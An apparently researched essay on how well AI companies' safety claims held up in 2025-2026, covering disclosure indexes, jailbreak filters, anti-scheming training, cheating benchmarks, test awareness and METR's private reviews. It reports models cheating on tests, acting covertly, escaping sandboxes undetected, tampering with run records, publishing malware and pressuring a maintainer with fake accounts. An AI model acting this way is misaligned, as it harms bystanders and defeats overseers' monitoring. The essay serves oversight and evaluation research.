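| OpenAI | Similar to Anthropic's, but somewhat weaker | A statement that it had "sufficiently minimized" the risk, with no substance |
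| Google DeepMind | Almost none; its report didn't say that it blocks bad outputs | A credible claim to meet a standard too low for the risk |
| xAI | A mention of "filters", with no description of them | A claim that AI Lab Watch finds "very implausible" |

Anthropic did best overall, but its security claim shows why readers should check the definitions. The company said it was highly protected against organised criminals, among others, but its standard excluded insiders who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights. This exclusion is large because many attackers could hack an insider, and Anthropic added it shortly before it had to meet the standard. The problem was easier to see at xAI, which said that its models refused almost all harmful requests, yet its model would answer direct questions about making the nerve agent sarin. Stein-Perlman allows that this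 may have been intentional, if the safeguards were narrow but effective.

Companies could also support claims about safeguards with published research, but there was little of it. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from five leading companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. The researchers used an AI model to help identify 1,178 papers about safety and reliability and sort them into eight topics. The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. Only four papers in the database dealt with moderation and filtering, the methods that companies were about to rely on in biology.

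The same study searched titles and abstracts for risky uses and effects of AI, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. These accounted for just 4% of the companies' papers on generative AI and 6% of the universities'. Not one dealt with addiction to AI or relationships with it. (An earlier count, by Delaney and colleagues in 2024, covered 80 company papers and only technical research on safety before release. Strauss and colleagues found a broadly similar emphasis in their larger sample.)

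The count suggests that a reader who doubted a company's filters in mid-2025 would have found few published studies to consult. But paper counts are weak evidence about any particular claim. One excellent paper on filters would be better evidence than fifty mediocre ones, and this count leaves out system cards, where companies now describe much of their safety work. The count also doesn't show that companies neglect safety in general. After adjusting for shared authorship, safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers, compared with 12% of the universities'.

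### Scores for openness and scores for safety

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose, from their training data and computing power to their risk evaluations and the effects of their products. The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 in 2023. IBM got 95, the highest score in the index's history. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta were in a middle group of seven companies that averaged 36. xAI and Midjourney got 14 each and, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, shared no information about their models' risks or what they did to reduce them.

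The fall from 58 to 41 overstates how much companies changed. In 2025, the researchers replaced many of the indicators and added some secretive companies, such as xAI and DeepSeek. They also had to gather the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic, whereas every company submitted a report in 2024. But some of the decline is real, because a few companies stopped disclosing information they used to share.

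Wan and colleagues found that companies usually publish evaluations of their flagship models, but often without enough detail for outsiders to reproduce them. They also found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests. Without that information, readers can't tell whether a model scored well because it is capable or because it had memorized the answers.

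This index measures how much a company discloses, so a high score, such as IBM's 95, doesn't mean that its models are safe. A company that candidly described a dangerous model could also score well. A low score means that outsiders have less information for judging safety, but it doesn't show that the models are dangerous.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is an attempt to grade safety itself. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine companies until June 3, 2026. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, on a scale where 4.0 is an A and 2.0 is a C. Anthropic came first with 2.66, followed by OpenAI with 2.28, Google DeepMind with 2.01 and Meta with 1.32. The other five, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, scored below 1.

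The separate grades show how far openness and safety can come apart. Anthropic got a B+ for sharing information but a D+ for "existential safety", which covers its plans and research for controlling far more capable AI. No company did better than a D+ there. (The information grade isn't a pure measure of openness, since its ten indicators include whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence for the time being.)

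The index also can't be used to check whether companies' claims are true, because the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't independently verify them and has to assume that official reports are truthful. If a company exaggerated how well its monitoring worked, the experts might give it a better grade. The index therefore gives readers little reason to believe a claim they already doubted, but it is useful for comparing what companies say they do and for spotting things that none of them claims to do.

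### What companies can say in reply

Companies publish far more than they used to. The June 2024 system card for Claude 3.5 had six pages of assessment, according to Workroom Productions (2026), while the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview had more than 200. Free Systems' *Model Cards* counts about 28,000 words in OpenAI's September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra. Reed and colleagues, who were quite critical of the 2025 reports, also had the impression that reporting had become more detailed.

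A long report can still leave out information readers need. The Claude 4 card of May 2025 was 122 pages long. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) counted 36 pages on tests for the most severe risks and about two on evaluations by outsiders. The card was also one of the three in the STREAM comparison, and it did not include a single example question from its biology tests.

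Some details are hazardous to publish, and a sample question about bioweapons could be one of them. The STREAM comparison therefore counted missing details as reported if the company said it had left them out because they were sensitive and a third party had confirmed them. It also suggests blacking out the most sensitive part of an example, such as the name of a pathogen, as OpenAI did in a 2024 study. Publishing a single example would also do little to help developers train for the test.

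Companies might also say that they judge the evidence as a whole, so no single score could decide their conclusion. The science of testing is young, and Reed and colleagues accept that this approach can be reasonable. They ask only for an example of results that would indicate a substantially higher risk, which the company could later revise. OpenAI already used "indicative thresholds" internally in 2025, so it had done much of this work, but readers of the o3 report couldn't see the thresholds.

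Companies that publish more give critics more to fault, so the most open companies can look the worst. Anthropic published thresholds for many of its individual tests, which allowed Stein-Perlman to call two of those thresholds absurd. Google DeepMind published both of its scores for AI research ability, which gave critics one of their best examples. Reed and colleagues left out some other companies because their reports contained too little to compare. A fair reader would therefore count a missing report as worse than a flawed one, but a company's conclusions still need to follow from its evidence, even if a rival published none.

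Published reports aren't the only evidence, of course, and METR has reviewed some that companies keep private.

### Reports in 2026

By mid-2026 companies had fixed some of the faults of 2025, but not the main one. They did fairly well on elicitation. The Future of Life Institute found that the leading companies documented tests on versions of their models that lacked the usual refusals and had supporting software to help them work. Its reviewers credited Anthropic with strong elicitation in its tests of AI research ability and scheming.

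The thresholds in companies' safety frameworks have improved much less. The institute found that they were still rarely quantitative, and it advised Anthropic to replace its qualitative ones. Its evidence stops in early June, before the autumn releases, but the problem remained in November, when Mowshowitz asked what biology score would have crossed the threshold for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's August risk report does at least set out its argument in eight numbered claims, which readers can challenge one by one.

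Outside parties still rarely checked the companies' own evaluations. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic had "no independent audit and minimal external footprint", and another wrote that Google DeepMind had no formal audit. No company had run a trial with human volunteers to measure how much its flagship model would help someone do harm, although Anthropic had reported such an experiment for Claude 4 in 2025.

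OpenAI was the only company to disclose when outside testing took place relative to its own use of a model. It said that the outside tests finished only after a period of broad internal use.

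## How have safety claims held up when outsiders could test them?

Since 2025, outsiders have been able to test several prominent safety claims, at least in part. In the first four cases here, none of the claims turned out to be invented, but the tests usually confirmed something narrower than the announcement had led people to believe. All four cases come from companies that chose to allow a test, so they probably make the industry look better than it is.

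### Filters against jailbreaks

In February 2025 Anthropic announced filters that it said blocked the great majority of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer questions its developer trained it to refuse. The filters, called Constitutional Classifiers, are separate AI models that read the user's prompts and the main model's answers and block those that look dangerous. Anthropic tried 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They worked 86% of the time without the filters and 4.4% with them, while the share of ordinary requests that Claude refused rose by only 0.38 percentage points.

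Anthropic published a paper on the method but did not release the classifiers, so outsiders could not study them offline. Instead, it put a protected version of Claude on a public web page for a week and invited people to try to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. By Anthropic's count, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. Four got through all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak, meaning a single approach that works on every question.

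So jailbreaking Claude had become much harder. But the most impressive result in the announcement, that earlier testers had found no universal jailbreak in more than 3,000 hours, came from a prototype that refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Later testers jailbroke the practical version within a week. Anthropic hadn't hidden the difference and had warned that the filters might not stop every universal jailbreak. It also deserves some credit for running a test it could visibly fail.

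The result has also become dated. Passing a test shows only that a safeguard withstood the attackers who took part. In February 2026, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported an automated attack that found universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers.

Outsiders no longer need an invitation to run this sort of test. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests started in December 2026, reports how well 54 models resist jailbreaks about biological weapons. Single attempts succeeded 2.9% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Those rates are low, but attackers can try repeatedly. At 2.9%, 24 attempts would give an attacker about an even chance of at least one success if the attempts were independent, which they aren't quite.

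### A method for reading models

In March 2025 Anthropic said it could trace some of the steps a model takes to reach an answer. Its method, circuit tracing, builds a more readable stand-in for the model out of features, which are patterns of activity that tend to correspond to a concept. It then maps how the features affect one another. When researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the map had a feature for Texas between the question and the answer. They replaced the Texas features with California ones, and the model answered Sacramento. Anthropic acknowledged that the method gave its researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

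Nobody outside Anthropic could repeat this on Haiku, because the company keeps the model's weights and the stand-in private. But in May 2025 it released code for using the method on models whose weights anyone can download. Researchers used the code to find similar multi-step reasoning in Google's Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. By August, people at Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and Goodfire had joined Anthropic in publishing a review of results from this research.

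One of the more striking findings has travelled less well. Anthropic had reported that Haiku picks its rhyming word before it starts writing a line of verse. Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen, in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for the same thing in the open Qwen 3 models. The models often settled on a rhyme early, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead. This doesn't refute the finding, since Haiku is a different model and planning seems to increase with size. (It isn't a fully independent check either, because Ameisen works at Anthropic and helped to develop the method.)

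Outsiders can therefore use the method and get sensible results, but they still have to take Anthropic's word for the findings about Claude itself. The same is true of Anthropic's reports about the internals of its newer models, such as the test-awareness figure of 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2. Outsiders can reasonably trust these measurements a little more now that the code is public, but not as much as if someone outside Anthropic had made them.

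### Training against covert behaviour

In September 2025, OpenAI reported training that reduced covert actions by its models, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. The training taught versions of o3 and o4-mini to read a set of principles against deception and reason about them before acting. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that specialises in this kind of behaviour, worked with OpenAI to test the models before and after the training. They used 26 evaluations, with more than 180 environments, that differed from the training material. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

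Companies rarely publish this kind of before-and-after comparison. Apollo could also read the models' written reasoning, which OpenAI hides from ordinary customers. But OpenAI didn't release the retrained models, so a third party couldn't repeat the test. Apollo also published the work jointly with OpenAI, whose method it was testing.

The researchers found the main weakness themselves. The models often reasoned that they were probably being tested. Covert behaviour became rarer when the researchers strengthened that suspicion and more common when they weakened it, so they concluded that they couldn't rule out that test awareness caused part of the improvement. The reduction in Apollo's tests was real, but nobody has shown that it would be anywhere near thirtyfold in ordinary use.

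### Rivals as testers

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results in August. Each company tested through the other's developer interface, with some outer safeguards relaxed, and neither had access to the other's weights or training data. Because a rival has a strong incentive to look for faults, its praise is more credible than the developer's own.

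Anthropic found that o3 behaved as well as or better than its own models in most tests, which supports what OpenAI had said about its reasoning models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse, cooperating much more readily with simulated misuse, including requests about drugs and weapons. The GPT-4.1 result is more informative because OpenAI had released that model in April without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. OpenAI had made hardly any claims about GPT-4.1's safety that a customer could check, and Anthropic's tests supplied some of the missing evidence.

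OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were good at following a developer's instructions over a user's when the two conflicted, but worse than OpenAI's reasoning models at resisting jailbreaks. They also made few factual errors on one set of tests, partly because they declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions, which might make them less useful to customers.

Both companies warned against exact comparisons because each knew much better how to test its own models. Each also inspected the other's models generally rather than trying to reproduce specific figures from its system card, so the exercise supports the companies' broad descriptions of their models more than any particular number.

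### An outside score for cheating

A standing test that AI developers don't control would be more useful than occasional exercises like these, and the Frontier Hazard Tracker is a decent attempt at one. Gray Swan, which runs it, writes the tests, keeps the questions private so that developers can't train on them, and says it publishes every result. At launch, the tracker had 17 benchmarks and covered 78 models.

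*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a benchmark that measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one example, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using.

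| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The two Claude figures and the bottom two come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), which also reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven of the 20 places.

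Outside testing gives some support to Anthropic's description of its latest models. In Anthropic's own sandbox test, Mythos 5.2, which is Fable 5.2 with different safeguards, strayed in 3.1% of cases, against 3.3% for Opus 5.5. Gray Swan also found that Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 did about equally well. The two tests measure different behaviour, so it is partly luck that their numbers are similar. But both suggest that Anthropic's newest model is well behaved by current standards and not much better than the one released two months earlier. peralice's first result was more favourable to Fable 5.2, which cheated on about 10% of runs, against about 30% for Opus 5.5. After looking more closely, peralice tentatively concluded that the two models lie, overclaim and exploit weak graders about equally often.

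In the table, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost eight times as often as its Gemini 4 Neon, so a general statement about a company's models can be a poor guide to any one of them.

Small differences in the table don't deserve much weight. Each score is an average over 25 scenarios, so a single scenario can change it by up to 4 percentage points. That could account for the gap between Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon, but the gap between either of them and Grok 4.7 is too large to come from one scenario.

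Gray Swan, an AI security company, also has a commercial interest in the subject. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports $300,000 in prizes for people who can jailbreak leading models. Gray Swan's tracker also includes a result for a system using its own product, Cygnet. A second tester would therefore be useful, though Gray Swan's conflict of interest is much smaller than that of a developer grading its own model.

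Other outside tests found far more cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, audited 1,518 runs by 22 models on 23 hacking tasks and found that 37.1% of the successes under an ordinary prompt involved cheating. Explicit warnings reduced the overall cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. These results don't contradict Gray Swan's 0.8%, because they came mostly from hacking tasks, which may lead to more cheating than office work does. But they mean that readers shouldn't treat 0.8% as GPT-6.2 Astra's general cheating rate.

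Kouremetis also points out that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported near-perfect scores on a hacking benchmark without an audit for cheating. If some of those passes were cheats, the card overstated how well the model could hack and did not show how readily it broke rules. A score that makes a model look too capable can therefore hide a safety problem, although companies and their critics usually worry about scores that make a model look too weak to be dangerous.

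### When a model suspects a test

Test awareness is the main reason why passing an outside test doesn't settle a claim about real use. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model cheats on 1% of the tasks it identifies as possible tests and 20% of other tasks. If it identifies 96% of test runs as possible tests, an evaluator will measure a cheating rate of about 1.8%. If it identifies only 10% of real tasks that way, its customers will experience a rate of about 18%. This gap can arise without any mistake by the evaluator, and keeping the questions private wouldn't prevent it, because a model can recognise the style of a test it has never seen.

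The 96% in that example is real, but the other three inputs are invented. AISI examined a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, and in one alignment test the model considered whether it might be under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to the Chinese news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026). The gap between the two cheating rates matters most, because a model that suspects a test in nearly every run may behave the same way whether or not it does.

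Anthropic's 43% for the same model doesn't conflict with AISI's 96%. Anthropic counted only cases in which the awareness shaped a choice, while AISI counted every run in which the model considered the possibility. Anthropic's measure is closer to what outsiders need to know, though it leaves out how the behaviour changed. It does show a trend, since the corresponding figures cheema quotes were 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 36% for Opus 5.5.

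Outside evidence on the size of the effect is thin. In peralice's experiment, one line about a benchmark cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%, which suggests a large effect. The same line barely affected the previous model, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. If that pattern is general, tests that gave a fair picture of Anthropic's models in September gave too favorable a picture by November, and a reader who compared the two models' scores would have overestimated the improvement. peralice ran the experiment in a couple of days on one environment, so it is more a reason to run a bigger study than a basis for correcting anyone's figures.

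AISI's wider findings are consistent with this. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. In one experiment, researchers told models to try to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. When Mythos 5.2 did try to escape the weakest sandbox, it succeeded without setting off an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

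AISI's 45% and Anthropic's 3.1% can both be right, because Anthropic measured how often the model tends to stray, while AISI tested whether it could stray undetected when told to. Mythos 5.2 also refused to take part in 64% of AISI's runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all of them. Together, the two figures are less reassuring than Anthropic's alone.

AISI's report supports some claims that companies would presumably have preferred not to make. 凤凰网科技 notes that Google DeepMind had already said Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than its predecessors, and that OpenAI had reported a significant fall in how well monitors could use GPT-6 Astra's reasoning. OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had tried to tamper with records of their own runs. An outside test then showed the same trend.

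### The incidents of 2026

The four break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026 and a fifth incident during AISI's testing gave outsiders an unplanned check on Anthropic's earlier statements. In all five, a Claude model was doing a hacking exercise without its usual safeguards and took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. AISI had given the model internet access on purpose, whereas a setup mistake had left the internet open in Anthropic's four cases. In the worst of those four, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems installed. AISI (2026) says that its incident caused no real-world harm, although Mythos 5 had created fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code.

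Anthropic had disclosed that its models could misbehave. In its April risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, it said the model appeared to be the best-aligned it had released, but immediately added that both this model and Opus 4.6 could take concerning actions to get around obstacles. An early version of Opus 4.6 was responsible for one of the break-ins, in January. System cards had also described Mythos Preview searching for users' credentials and Claude Fable 5 reasoning its way into price-fixing during a business simulation.

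The incidents therefore confirm that the behaviour Anthropic had described was real, but contradict the impression that it was mild. Anthropic concedes that they were more severe than anything in its system cards and that its testing before release gave no warning of them, though it says they were not a new kind of misalignment. A careful reader of the cards would have expected a model that snoops and cuts corners, but not one that attacks strangers' computers for hours.

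It is harder to say whether the system cards were wrong. A card describes how a model behaved in certain tests, and Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within the rules, so the incidents fall outside the scope of those tests. But people read system cards to learn how a model will behave in untested situations, and Anthropic does the same when it decides whether to release one. If the cards apply only to the situations tested, they lose most of their value. It is also awkward for Anthropic that the evidence was already in its own files, since the January break-in had happened three months before the April report and nobody had noticed it.

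Claims about released products have held up better. Anthropic later ran Fable 5's filters over the records of the three break-ins it had analysed in depth, and found that the filters would have blocked all three. Fable's customers were using a model with those filters on, so the incidents are little evidence against the claim that the public product was safe from this kind of attack. But this is another test that Anthropic ran on itself.

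One claim failed outright. In July Anthropic described the break-ins as closer to operational failures, and said that Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. Anthropic later reran Mythos 5 from points in the original record, edited to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model became more likely to mention possible harm, but it mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blames recklessness and "biased reasoning", meaning that the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way justified continuing. It says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. It has published the full Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can judge the new explanation.

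AISI reached a similar view independently. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the institute's exercise and found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it would say that an attack would harm real people. The problem was worst in Mythos 5, but other companies' models showed similar results.

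Anthropic's newest claim is that its later models do better. It built simulated versions of the incidents and ran eight models through them:

| Model | Took a severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Tried to leave the sandbox in coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
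| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 are clearly better than Mythos 5. But in the hacking exercise they look no better than Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and may be somewhat worse. Both of those older models were involved in real break-ins, so the progress in that exercise is mostly a recovery from one bad model. The sandbox results are more encouraging, because the rate of attempts to leave the sandbox falls fairly steadily across the newer models. Anthropic's caption names Mythos 5 as the model most likely to try to leave, but its chart shows the highest rate for Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic advises against reading too much into the exact order, because an AI auditor improvised the scenarios and tried to provoke bad behaviour.

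Test awareness makes these results harder to interpret. The usual worry is that a model behaves better when it suspects a test, but in every run of the hacking exercise with severe harm, the model had decided that at least part of the situation was fake. It was right, since Anthropic had invented the whole scenario. The test may therefore overstate how dangerous the models are, if they would hold back from attacking real people. But the belief may also be an excuse, as it seems to have been in the real incidents, in which case the harm counts in full. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model says it thinks the situation is simulated, which seems the safer policy after July.

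It isn't clear why the later models improved. Anthropic suspects better training environments, and found that adding alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a held-out test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the cause is better training or the models' awareness of being evaluated. More outside testing would help, but it requires the company's consent. Jones's *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (2026) reports that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. AISI did test Mythos 5.2 before its release in November.

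The incidents also weaken Anthropic's reassuring figure of under 0.01% for how often its monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 getting around safety controls. A low rate of detected misbehaviour is weak evidence of good behaviour if a model's own reasoning can stop the monitor from flagging it. When Anthropic ran part of the monitoring system from its August risk report on the record of the Mythos 5 break-in, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because it relied on the model's written claim that everything was simulated. With the model's reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. Anthropic has since added another monitor aimed at incidents like these, and its newer blocking monitors catch them reliably.

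## What do evaluators find when companies show them private evidence?

Tests of a released model can't settle a claim about how a company trained it or how quickly the company's research is moving, so someone has to look at the company's own records. METR has done this several times since 2025, mostly at Anthropic. It has generally agreed that the risk was low, but it has also found mistakes and, in November 2026, a public statement that was more confident than the private version it was based on.

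### The 2025 pilot

In the summer of 2025 Anthropic wrote a trial report on sabotage, meaning harmful actions a misaligned model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The report covered nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors, and argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 was very low but not negligible. The evaluator METR agreed with the overall conclusion and with Anthropic's view of all nine in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), published that October.

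METR saw the unredacted report, a draft critique by another team at Anthropic, and sample data from earlier alignment tests. It also asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions, for example that nobody had trained the model to hide an ability or seen it deliberately do badly on a test. METR can't publish Anthropic's answers.

At least one answer that a company gave evaluators was too confident. Anthropic first indicated that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Such pressure matters because a model punished for writing down bad intentions may simply stop writing them down. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, so it revised parts of the report. A reader of the public version could not have caught the error,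 and Anthropic seems to have missed it until METR asked.

METR also tried to find out whether the checklist answers were honest. It asked to interview employees who hadn't seen what their employer had written, and Anthropic let it contact volunteers and other staff privately. This is a good check because a company that wanted to mislead METR would have to get its staff to tell the same story. But METR had done only one interview by the time it published, and it noticed no substantial inconsistencies. It also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much effective computing power had gone into each model. METR acknowledged that its practices wouldn't be robust to a developer that tried to game the review.

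METR's agreement therefore protected reasonably well against honest mistakes but not much against deception. METR did find problems, and Anthropic fixed many of them before the review was published. An earlier draft listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. METR found no critical issues, which it defined as those likely to change the main conclusion.

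METR disagreed with Anthropic mainly about whether Opus 4 could have bad intentions without showing them. Anthropic argued that the model couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that some misaligned behaviour might be "instinctual", so the model wouldn't need to reason about it in writing. The model might also recognise tests without writing out its reasoning, which would make Anthropic's alignment tests less reassuring than they looked. METR considered this unlikely, partly because Opus 4 had such limited abilities, but that reason becomes weaker as models become more capable.

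METR was also unimpressed by trials in which Anthropic planted bad behaviour in a model and asked auditors to find it. The auditors succeeded, but the planted behaviour was broad, common and easy to trigger, so the trials provided little evidence about whether auditors would notice rare and subtle bad behaviour.

METR advised Anthropic to put more effort into finding and documenting incidents, so that a statement that it had found none would be more convincing. That advice looks better with hindsight, because Anthropic later overlooked the January break-in until it was preparing material for METR. As with the checklist answer, Anthropic found its own mistake because an outsider was going to examine its work.

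Anthropic had also asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions. They were small and mostly covered how the company trains its models and filters their training data. METR judged that they reasonably balanced Anthropic's commercial interests against the public's interest in knowing. Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication under a non-disclosure agreement and made no changes.

### A conclusion METR shared and evidence it didn't accept

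METR (2026) reviewed another sabotage report in March, on Claude Opus 4.6, again with access to the unredacted version. That month a METR employee also finished a three-week exercise attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, and found several new vulnerabilities. According to METR's *Updates*, a similar exercise at OpenAI, published in October, also revealed new vulnerabilities. These results give outsiders reason to be slightly less confident when either company says that its monitoring would catch a misbehaving model. They don't show that the monitoring is useless, since such exercises are meant to find vulnerabilities.

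METR made its sharpest criticism of a risk report on May 8, 2026. Anthropic had argued in its February risk report that Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought the report didn't give enough evidence to show this.

Anthropic's evidence included a survey about how its staff used the model. METR thought the results were weak evidence of the overall level of risk. It objected to the small sample, the survey's framing and the coarse answer options, and its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one, which matters more in such a small sample.

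The larger problem was that Anthropic's argument concentrated on whether AI could fully automate research. METR pointed out that AI could make AI research much faster well before it could do the whole job, and that this might be dangerous too.

METR agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had had to rely on Anthropic's original report alone. It was persuaded by evidence that arrived after the release of Opus 4.6, including its own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. Someone told only that METR agreed would assume that Anthropic's report had persuaded it.

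Anthropic planned to correct the report, and METR took the expected changes into account in a second review, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR notes there that it had no specific redactions to comment on. But Anthropic had relied substantially on internal test suites, monitoring and the survey, which it summarised instead of publishing, and METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that material out. A report with no redactions can still withhold most of the evidence, without showing readers where material is missing.

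### Rules for reporting on four companies

Also in May, METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) on AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company had given METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and to a range of non-public information. The report is useful here mainly because it describes who controlled what the public could read.

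Each company approved which of its own secrets METR could disclose, but none had the right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments. METR rightly regards this as a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements.

The companies still had a lot of protection. A company could withdraw silently any time before approving the use of its information. It could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about itself, and METR told readers about this only where it considered the redactions highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledges that some interesting supporting details were redacted without a note.

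The rule allowing silent exits is probably the worst of these for readers, because it leaves outsiders unable to tell whether a result exists, which is the doubt Dye described. All four named companies stayed, so the rule may have hidden nothing this time, but readers can't know whether a fifth company joined and then left after seeing how the assessment was going.

To its credit, METR discloses that it also sometimes left out an unflattering claim because it was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Leaving out a claim that can't be defended is good practice, but METR explains this choice partly by its need for strong working relationships with companies, and it doesn't mention leaving out any flattering claims. This suggests that METR held criticism to a higher standard than praise.

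### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic had published its next risk report by August 14, when SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) appeared. In the report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

This remark about productivity was also a safety claim, because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the company's commitments for managing severe risks, has a threshold for progress that AI has dramatically accelerated. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold has two conditions. First, Anthropic must observe or expect its models' capabilities improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Second, the acceleration must plausibly be due to AI automating the work, rather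 than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

METR calls this an early warning threshold. If each model helps to build a better one, dangerous abilities could arrive faster than anyone can test for them, so Anthropic wants to be warned early. When Anthropic said that the factor was not yet 2, it was in effect telling readers that it had not reached the threshold.

Anthropic was less certain in the private version. According to Brinsa (2026), *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the company's central estimate there was just below 2, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". When METR did the arithmetic on the private figures, one leading indicator put the acceleration at 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

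The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, since 1.97 is less than 2. But nobody can measure the pace of research to within 2%, so the difference is meaningless. Anthropic believed it was probably a little under the threshold and plausibly over it, but told the public only that it was under. An employee checking the statement for falsehoods could have passed it, as with OpenAI's scores for GPT-4o. The statement misled people by leaving out the uncertainty, which mattered because the estimate was so close to the threshold that the true figure could have been on either side.

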